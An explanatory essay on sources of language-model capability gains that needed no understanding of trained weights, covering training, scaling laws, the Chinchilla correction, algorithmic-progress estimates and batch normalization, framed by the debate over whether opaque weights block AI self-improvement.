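# Sources of AI capability gains that required no understanding of trained weights

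## What it means to improve a network without understanding it

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights, that no person chose. An automatic procedure called training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network does well on a large set of examples. Deep learning, the branch of AI that works with large neural networks, produced the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developers of these models write the training procedure and can read every line of it, but knowing what the trained weights represent is much harder. The field of interpretability studies that question.

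Language models have still improved quickly. Developers used more computing power and better data, changed the networks' internal layout, found faster ways to do the arithmetic, and learned to get more out of a model after its first training. In a long-running debate, some people argue that an AI system cannot improve itself as long as neither it nor anyone else can read its weights the way a programmer reads code. Whether these improvements required knowing what trained weights represent is relevant to that claim.

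### How training sets the weights

A language model predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. At a single position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for a quarter, and 0 for a probability of one. Developers average this over text that they kept out of training and call the result the validation loss.

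To reduce the loss, the training code computes a gradient: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone rose a little. It then moves every weight a small distance the other way:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

The factor η is the learning rate, a hyperparameter, or setting, that the developer picks. With a weight of 0.300, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.280. A large training run repeats this step many thousands of times on all the weights at once, usually with refinements to the rule called optimizers. The rule uses only slopes, not information about what a weight is for or which fact or habit it helps to store. In that sense, the most basic operation in deep learning improves a network without any understanding of its contents.

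### The transformer in outline

Today's leading language models are transformers, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Attention multiplies each vector by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, which gives raw scores, or logits. The softmax function turns the logits into shares that add up to one, and the position receives a mixture of the values in those shares. In symbols, this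 is softmax(QKᵀ/√k)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and k is the length of a query. The feed-forward part then multiplies the vector at each position by one table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second table. After the last layer, one more table produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these into the probabilities of the next token.

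This description specifies shapes and operations but contains no knowledge of the world. A trained model can complete "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw" because its weights store that fact somewhere, although nobody wrote it into the code.

### The recipe and the weights

The training recipe is everything that people choose before and during training: the architecture, data, optimizer, schedule, settings and code. It is small compared with the trained network. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, where d is the length of the vectors in the residual stream. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 96 layers and a d of 12,288, which gives about 174 billion weights. Those two numbers determine roughly how many weights there are, but training has to find their values.

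Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, make the same distinction in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). Their table of what "self-improvement" has meant in AI lists five things a system might learn to change: its weights, its training data, its objective, its architecture and its overall code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. Systems that search for better architectures or rewrite algorithms work on the recipe.

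Programmers sometimes compare the recipe to source code and the weights to the compiled program. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a compiler translates instructions that somebody wrote, whereas training puts a great deal into the weights that nobody wrote. Developers therefore cannot learn what the weights encode by reading the recipe. Many changes to a recipe also do nothing for an existing network. Developers normally have to train a new network to benefit from a new architecture, so an AI that improved the recipe in this way would be improving its successor.

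### Seed AI and the objection from opaque weights

People were arguing about self-improving AI long before language models worked well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer who later became known for warning of AI's dangers, coined the term "seed AI" in the 1990s. In a mailing list message titled *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined it as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. Another member of the list had asked what it would mean for a program to understand anything, and Yudkowsky answered with a link to a design document.

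Yudkowsky (2002) gave a fuller definition in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describing an AI that begins weak and works on small parts of itself, using clear measures of performance that its programmers supply. As it comes to understand more of its own design, each improvement can help it find the next. Yudkowsky divided this growth in understanding into four epochs. In the first, the AI can only rework code in ways that leave the algorithm unchanged, as an optimizing compiler does. In the second, it has some idea of what the code is for, enough to see what two implementations of one data structure have in common. In the third, it can connect simple internal measures of usefulness with particular algorithms, so it can invent and test new ones. It is only in the fourth that it can connect an abstract idea of intelligence to its own thinking, and that thinking to its source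 code and stored data. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* includes the definition at length, alongside the judgment that today's models are general and useful enough to count as a start.

Yudkowsky had in mind a system that intelligent designers would assemble from subsystems with known purposes. The objection starts from the fact that a deep network has no such parts visible on its surface. The blog post *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026) states the objection clearly, although its central passage is an answer the blogger got from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. "The weights are not readable the way code is readable," according to the answer. A programmer looking at code sees variable names, control flow and the intention behind a design, while a language model looking at its own weights would find hundreds of billions of numbers and no legible concepts. The answer also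 invokes Gödel's incompleteness theorem, on the grounds that a system cannot be both the thing under analysis and the framework that analyzes it, and concludes that humans will have to keep supplying the outside view.

This argument depends on the premise that nobody, including the network itself, can read trained weights like code. It also depends on the usually unstated premise that improving a network requires reading its weights.

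The premise about reading is roughly true at present, though it need not stay true. The chatbot itself said that interpretability research has begun to scratch the surface. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence is intelligible in principle, even though people are far from understanding it today. Gödel's theorem adds little here. It shows that any consistent formal system that has workable rules and can express enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Someone who edits a training script, trains a second network and compares the two validation losses is not trying to prove anything about the network, so the theorem does not prevent them from improving it.

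The weak premise is the unstated one, that an AI must be able to read its own weights to improve itself. The usual reply is that people improved networks for years without being able to read them, so it is hard to see why an AI doing the same work would need to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the work in these terms. New ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and in between "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Anthropic has an interest in seeing this work as something its models can do, so its description needs checking against actual cases. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, separates a model that rewrites its own weights from one that improves the training pipeline and the software around the model, and thinks the near-term path is unlikely to start with rewriting weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement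 in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by what the system improves: its behavior in use, its policy through training, its evaluator, or the research process. A model could improve any of these without first deciphering its own weights.

Much of the disagreement is over which text counts as the source code. A program written by hand has only one candidate, but a network has two, the training script and the weights. An AI that can follow a training script and rewrite it sensibly meets the 1999 definition if the script counts as the source code, but not if the weights do. The conversation in the blog post shifts from one to the other when the blogger asks whether a language model would be examining "the code of the transformer" and gets an answer about weights.

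People have come this far without reading weights, but the reply leaves open whether the remaining gains are of the same sort and whether an AI has whatever those people relied on instead. Weston and Foerster point out that past advances took effort and involved many wrong directions and dead ends. Anthropic says humans still have the advantage in research taste, which it describes as judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

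An older, similar argument was about brains. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote an article in MIT Technology Review disputing the prediction that superhuman AI would bring about a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of progress, by 2045. In a passage that appears in the blog post *The Complexity Brake*, they observed that understanding a natural system more deeply requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the article applied the brake to building an intelligence from scratch as well as to understanding the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems that they do not understand. Cannon was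 writing about brains, and deep learning did not depend on scanning them, but in both cases the difficulty of understanding a system slows gains in capability only if those gains require understanding it.

### What a gain can rest on

Finding a capability gain requires some knowledge, even when it requires no understanding of trained weights. A researcher might use four kinds of knowledge to find one.

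| Kind of knowledge | What the researcher has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | The loss, speed or benchmark score of each version | Train two networks that differ in one function and keep the one with the lower validation loss |
| Training statistics | Summary numbers from a run, such as the size of the gradient or the largest logit | Notice that attention logits climb before a run fails, and cap them |
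| Theory | Mathematics of untrained networks or of optimization, or knowledge of the hardware | Scale the random starting weights so that signals keep their size from layer to layer |
| Learned internals | An account of what parts of a trained network represent or compute | Trace how a trained model copies a repeated phrase, and alter the architecture so that it learns this sooner |

Only learned internals amount to an understanding of trained weights.

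Anthropic runs a test that judges only outcomes. With each new release, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The score is based only on speed and the checks, so scoring requires no understanding of what the small model's weights represent. Proposing a faster version, however, may well draw on knowledge of how chips work.

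Engineers can use training statistics without understanding what the network has learned, though the two are easy to confuse because both come from inside the network. An engineer who sees the largest attention logit rise from 10 to 1,000 may conclude that the softmax will soon put nearly all its weight on a single position, and can fix this without knowing which words that attention head connects.

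Theory can improve a network before any trained weights exist. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by its own random weight. If inputs and weights are independent and average zero, the variance of the sum is n × (variance of a weight) × (variance of an input). With a thousand inputs and a weight variance of one, the variance grows a thousandfold at every layer, so after four layers a typical value is about a million times too large, ignoring the nonlinear functions between layers. Setting the weight variance to 1/n keeps the variance constant from layer to layer. Anyone can derive this on paper before training begins, when the weights are still random, so the result is not a guess, but it requires no knowledge of what the network has learned.

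A change that required no understanding of the weights was therefore not necessarily blind. Blind search makes random changes and keeps whichever do well. Yudkowsky described evolution this way and stressed its limits, such as its inability to make two changes together that help only in combination. A researcher can make such a pair of changes without knowing anything about the learned internals, for example by raising the learning rate and adding a safeguard that makes the higher rate tolerable. The chatbot's answer in *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* covers evolutionary search without understanding, human engineers with AI tools, and an AI with insight into itself. It omits an AI that reasons well about optimization or hardware but knows nothing about its own learned internals.

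Discoveries often combine several kinds of knowledge. A derivation may suggest a change that only a comparison of losses confirms, and an explanation in terms of learned internals may come years after the change is widely adopted. For the dispute over self-improvement, the relevant knowledge is whatever was needed to find the change, which excludes explanations that came later. A change found by derivation still counts as derived if its final check was a measurement of validation loss.

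## Scale, and how much each other source has added

Developers can improve a language model by giving it more weights and training it on more text, without any new idea about how it should work. Both take compute, which developers count in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. Since 2020, developers have had formulas for predicting how far the loss will fall as the weights and text increase. Researchers later used the same formulas to compare scale, in a common unit, with everything else that has improved models.

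### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the best-known of these formulas, which researchers call scaling laws:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18%.

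Because these exponents are so small, halving the second term takes nearly eight times as many weights, and halving the third takes about twelve times as many tokens.

The constants came from finished training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, then fitted the five constants to the resulting losses. They had a theoretical reason for splitting the loss into three parts, but the theory they cited, for two-layer networks and for gradient methods in general, suggested exponents of about one half. The fitted exponents were much lower, so the theory could not have replaced the runs.

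Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had used much the same method two years earlier in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss followed power laws. Doubling the number of weights multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, with the number of weights fixed, had only a slight effect. They counted a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, on how model size and dataset size scale together, among the work closest to theirs.

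"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compares its laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and acknowledges that it has no solid theory for any of them. To use such a law, a developer needs to know how many weights a network has, but not what they represent.

### How the first allocation rule went wrong

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. The trade-off is easy to calculate with Kaplan and colleagues' approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOPs, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about 2N operations, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradients takes about 4N more.

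"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the network larger. In its fits, the best number of weights grew as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute, so ten times the compute called for a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many tokens. Other developers built models along these lines. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as OpenAI had used for the smaller GPT-3.

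Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their fits contradicted each other when extended far enough. At around a trillion weights, with a wide margin of error, the predicted loss fell below the lowest loss possible under their data law with so few tokens. They expected the laws to break down at or before that point, but the allocation rule was already misleading at the model sizes developers were building.

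Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had trained all their networks on one schedule, which lowered the learning rate gradually over about 130 billion tokens, and used the loss at earlier points to estimate the results of shorter runs. At those points the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a schedule of the right length. At a small budget, this distortion is worst for large networks because they train on the fewest tokens. The estimated best size for small budgets was therefore too low, which made the best size seem to rise faster with compute than it does. Kaplan and colleagues had tried other schedules and found little difference, but only for networks trained nearly to convergence, and the efficient runs they recommended stop well short of that.

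Size was another cause. Many of the earlier networks had fewer than 100 million weights, and the relation between compute and loss bends slightly, so a straight line fitted to small networks gives wrong predictions for large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite later researchers who also blamed a fixed warm-up period and the omission of the embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors.

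Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the right balance. In one, they set nine compute budgets and trained networks of many sizes for each, giving each network as many tokens as the budget allowed. Within each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller networks had too few weights and larger ones had seen too little text. They fitted a parabola to each budget's results to estimate the best size, then fitted a line through the nine estimates to predict the best size for larger budgets. By this method N should grow as C^0.49 and D as C^0.51, and the other two methods gave similar exponents. In a direct comparison at 10²¹ FLOPs, a network of 2.8 billion weights, close to their recommended size, reached a lower loss than one of 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's.

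### Dividing Gopher's budget

Gopher's training budget was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. Since C = 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C/(6N). With N at 280 billion weights, D is (5.76 × 10²³)/(6 × 2.8 × 10¹¹), or about 343 billion tokens, which is close to the 300 billion that DeepMind used. Putting these values of N and D into the formula gives the first row of this table, and the other rows divide the same budget differently.

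| Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size, A/N^a | Loss from limited data, B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 0.052 | 0.242 | 1.984 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.083 | 0.164 | 1.938 |
| 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.109 | 0.132 | 1.931 |
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.162 | 0.095 | 1.947 |

In the first row, limited data added nearly five times as much loss as limited size, so moving compute from weights to tokens lowers the loss. Raising N by 1% lowers the size term by about a%, but with compute fixed, it also cuts D by about 1%, which raises the data term by about b%. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel, when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. With the rounded constants, this happens at about 32 billion weights.

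Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size for this budget was between 40 and 70 billion weights, depending on the method. They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, so not quite all of the improvement came from the new balance of weights and tokens. The team had only these two comparable runs at full scale.

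Developers turned the result into a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why one ratio should serve for every compute budget. If a and b are equal, the condition for the lowest loss simplifies to D/N = (B/A)^(1/a), which does not depend on the budget C. With exponents of 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) notes that other groups have confirmed that weights and tokens should grow together, although the best ratio depends on the data, with higher-quality text needing fewer tokens per weight.

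Performance changes very little near the best network size, as the last two rows of the table show. A network of 10 billion weights would do only 0.016 worse than the best choice and would cost less than a third as much to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight to get a small model that is cheap to use.

### Measuring other gains in compute

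A compute multiplier is the factor by which a change cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed performance. If a new recipe reaches the same loss with half the FLOPs, its multiplier is 2. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated the multiplier for the Chinchilla correction by comparing how much compute each allocation rule needs to reach the same loss. The multiplier was 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM.

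The research group Epoch AI mainly wanted to estimate the combined effect of all algorithmic progress. It collected results for language models since 2012 and fitted statistical models that relate loss to size, data and date. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this rate implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

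Even so, Ho and colleagues attributed more of the improvement to scale, with 60 to 95% coming from more compute and training data and 5 to 40% from new algorithms. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. The split is more plausible given that compute grew by about seven powers of ten, while a factor of 22,000 is a little over four.

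This method has trouble separating the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger budgets, because the two arrived together. It also cannot estimate how much most individual inventions contributed. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that correcting for selection bias could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with ablation experiments. They trained small transformers, swapped one component at a time, and measured the compute needed to reach the same validation loss. Changes to the activation function, the encoding of word positions, the normalization, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer each gave less than a twofold gain. The figures here are from the current version of their paper and differ from those in the first version.

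The starting point was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, so it has no direct access to earlier words. Multiplying the individual gains together, including the gain from switching to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in these small models, but the complete modern recipe gave only 7.9-fold. If two changes fix the same weakness, the second adds little once the first is in place, so multiplying gains from separate papers tends to exaggerate the total.

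This left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they looked for the rest in gains that depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9. This excess loss fell as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and as C^−0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.33, so the transformer's multiplier slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute.

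The exponent for a modern transformer was 0.093, so the many changes since 2017 barely altered the slope. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that the LSTM predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as a transformer did, but predicted later tokens less well.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute they associate with 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's allocation gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction gave 3.7-fold, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. Most of the 2.6-fold gain comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. They took the twofold figure for these models from other papers.

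The product 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 is about 3,390, and the reported figure, calculated from unrounded factors, is roughly 3,360. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which can be divided into shares. The base-10 logarithms of the three factors are 2.55, 0.57 and 0.41, for a total of 3.53. The first two factors, which both grow with compute, account for 3.12 of this, or 88%. If budgets had stayed small, most of the measured progress would not have appeared, even with the same inventions.

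This also makes the rate of progress depend on which model researchers use for comparison. Suppose developers build a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and change nothing else. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with compute, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so the rate is zero. A steady exponential in the historical data therefore doesn't prove that there was a steady supply of new ideas.

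The curves extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data, and the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million weights. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it, and this analysis might even underestimate their share. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the mixture-of-experts gain grows with compute, to 7-fold at 10²² FLOPs in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

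I would trust the direction of this result well ahead of its size.

A slope measured in small networks can change in larger ones, and a small test can easily miss an improvement that appears only at scale. Both problems affect any search, human or automated, that relies on small models.

### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and loss is a poor way to compare datasets because the lowest achievable loss differs from one dataset to another. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that data explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. Part of the evidence is that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labeled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories by Millidge's estimate.

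An experiment published in September 2026 tested the idea directly. The researchers took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different pairings of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to help select useful pages. The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

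The two gains do not multiply. Changing both at once improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) would give 44-fold. The benchmarks also favor text that resembles them. Models trained on the Pile, which includes code, patents and medical papers, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, although the Pile's variety might well help with other tasks. At such small scales, the experiment would miss most of the benefit of changes that keep large runs stable or reduce the computation needed for long inputs. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text. The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate and did not test synthetic data. The result is good evidence that data mattered more than recipe changes for small models on these tests,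 but weak evidence about the largest models.

### Compute at the frontier

To study the strongest models, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It uses a regression to divide each score among compute, release date, developer and a remainder specific to the model.

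At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

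These are correlations, and the developer and model effects combine data, fine-tuning and everything else that a company does differently. The sample also ends before much of the later growth in reinforcement learning. Still, the highest scores in those years came mostly from using more compute, while good small models had to rely on other improvements.

### Disputes over the rate

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes disputes the claim that training efficiency has improved exponentially for years. Byrnes, who admits he has no experience training language models, accepts that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction were important, but estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to perhaps tenfold, or about 30% a year. On this view, the 8-month halving time comes largely from the method used to estimate it.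 If the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows tenfold because training budgets grow, the statistics show a tenfold algorithmic gain even if nobody changed the algorithm in those years.

One commenter replied that the data include many models from after 2018 with different sizes and dates, which should in principle make it possible to separate the effects of time and compute statistically, but conceded that the results are very noisy.

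Byrnes also questioned an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year in 2025, because he suspects double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use might drop from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only that the company has more chips. Gains of this kind are also limited, because a company can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

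These accounts leave out other gains. Byrnes lists training on human feedback, image handling, tool use and methods that make long inputs practical. Reasoning models are also missing, though Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that these models were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Another commenter named more than a dozen techniques, used in recent Chinese models, that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach replied that the paper was meant to explain only the years from 2012 to 2023.

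In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho agreed that better data and a few scale-dependent changes probably explain much of what the 2024 study had measured. Ho still guessed that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year when training after the first stage is included, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. That estimate tracks the model that needed the least training compute to reach each level of ability, so it is a better measure of how fast others can catch up with a known result than of how fast the frontier moves.

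The cost of reproducing GPT-2 provides a smaller-scale check. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat, a small open project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. Byrnes chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that the fall in price is consistent with a modest role for algorithms.

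*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examines an earlier reproduction of GPT-2, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. Hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation since the original run, and Karpathy's run needed about a third as many operations. The remaining factor of roughly two in cost came from better use of the chips. Gundlach doubts that better text was the main reason the run needed fewer operations, because OpenAI had probably trained on a small dataset ten or more times over, while Karpathy went through a larger one once. Gundlach estimates that better data quality alone, at a fixed dataset size, gave a two- to fourfold gain, and thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 far more cheaply just by collecting more of the same kind of text.

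## Normalization, residual connections and other architecture changes

Extra compute is only useful if larger networks can still be trained. In the early 2010s they often couldn't, and adding layers to an already deep network could make it worse. Two changes from 2015, batch normalization and residual connections, removed most of this obstacle. Both came from image recognition, and today's transformers use residual connections and a method closely related to batch normalization. The inventors explained why each change should work, and later tests of those explanations show how far the designs depended on them being right.

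### Batch normalization

Developers train networks on small groups of examples called batches. For each unit in a layer, batch normalization takes the unit's values across the batch and computes

x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε), then y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of those values, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β during training, so the outputs can have a different scale and center if that helps. If a unit has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four images, the mean and variance are both 5, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

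*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) presented its method as a remedy for a problem it named internal covariate shift. When training changes the weights of early layers, the inputs to later layers change too, and the later layers have to keep readjusting. The paper gave the example of the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 but only about 0.007 at an input of 5. If changes in earlier layers push a unit's typical input from 0 to 5, the gradient passing through that unit shrinks almost fortyfold.

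"Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift" tested the method on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The original network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy, and adding batch normalization alone reduced this to 13.3 million. The widely repeated figure of 14 times fewer steps comes from a version that needed 2.1 million. That version also used a learning rate five times as high, removed or weakened other safeguards against overfitting, and shuffled the data more thoroughly. Batch normalization contributed to this larger speedup too, because without it the network's weights grew beyond what the computer could represent at the higher learning rate.

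Batch normalization drew on mathematics and older practice, and developing it did not require knowing what a trained network had learned. Researchers had known since the 1990s that normalizing a network's inputs speeds up training. In early trials, Ioffe and Szegedy calculated the mean and variance separately from the gradient, and the model blew up. They worked out that this allowed a parameter to grow indefinitely without changing the loss, so they included the normalization in the gradient calculation.

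The batch normalization paper gave little direct evidence for its covariate shift explanation. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the inputs to one typical unit drifted less during training with batch normalization. Accuracy was also higher, but the experiment could not show that the steadier inputs were the cause.

### The alchemy debate

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, compared machine learning to alchemy in a speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where he was accepting an award for an older paper written with Benjamin Recht. He said the field produced practical results that its practitioners could not explain, and used batch normalization as an example.

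Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have usually come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because other methods came with mathematical guarantees.

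The two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepted that alchemical methods were important and had sped up the field, and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), the speakers said they wanted better experiments more than mathematical theory, and that Rahimi had accidentally skipped a sentence saying how well batch normalization worked. Both sides therefore agreed that people had made large gains without a good explanation. They were also arguing about why training works rather than what the trained weights represent.

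### Testing the explanation

An experiment of the kind Rahimi wanted was published within months. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained an image network with batch normalization. To undo the stability that batch normalization was supposed to provide, they added random noise after each normalization layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every training step. This made the inputs to the layers less stable than in a network without normalization, but the network still trained almost as well as with ordinary batch normalization. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

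Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of covariate shift. They calculated a layer's gradient, updated all the layers before it, and calculated the gradient again. If batch normalization kept later layers from having to readjust, the two gradients should have been more alike with it than without it, but they were often less alike.

This refutes the testable form of the original explanation, at least for these networks, because steady means and variances do not account for the faster training. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) explained the gains without covariate shift, but noted that the idea's loose definition made it hard to falsify. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the covariate shift explanation seems invalid, while *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches it.

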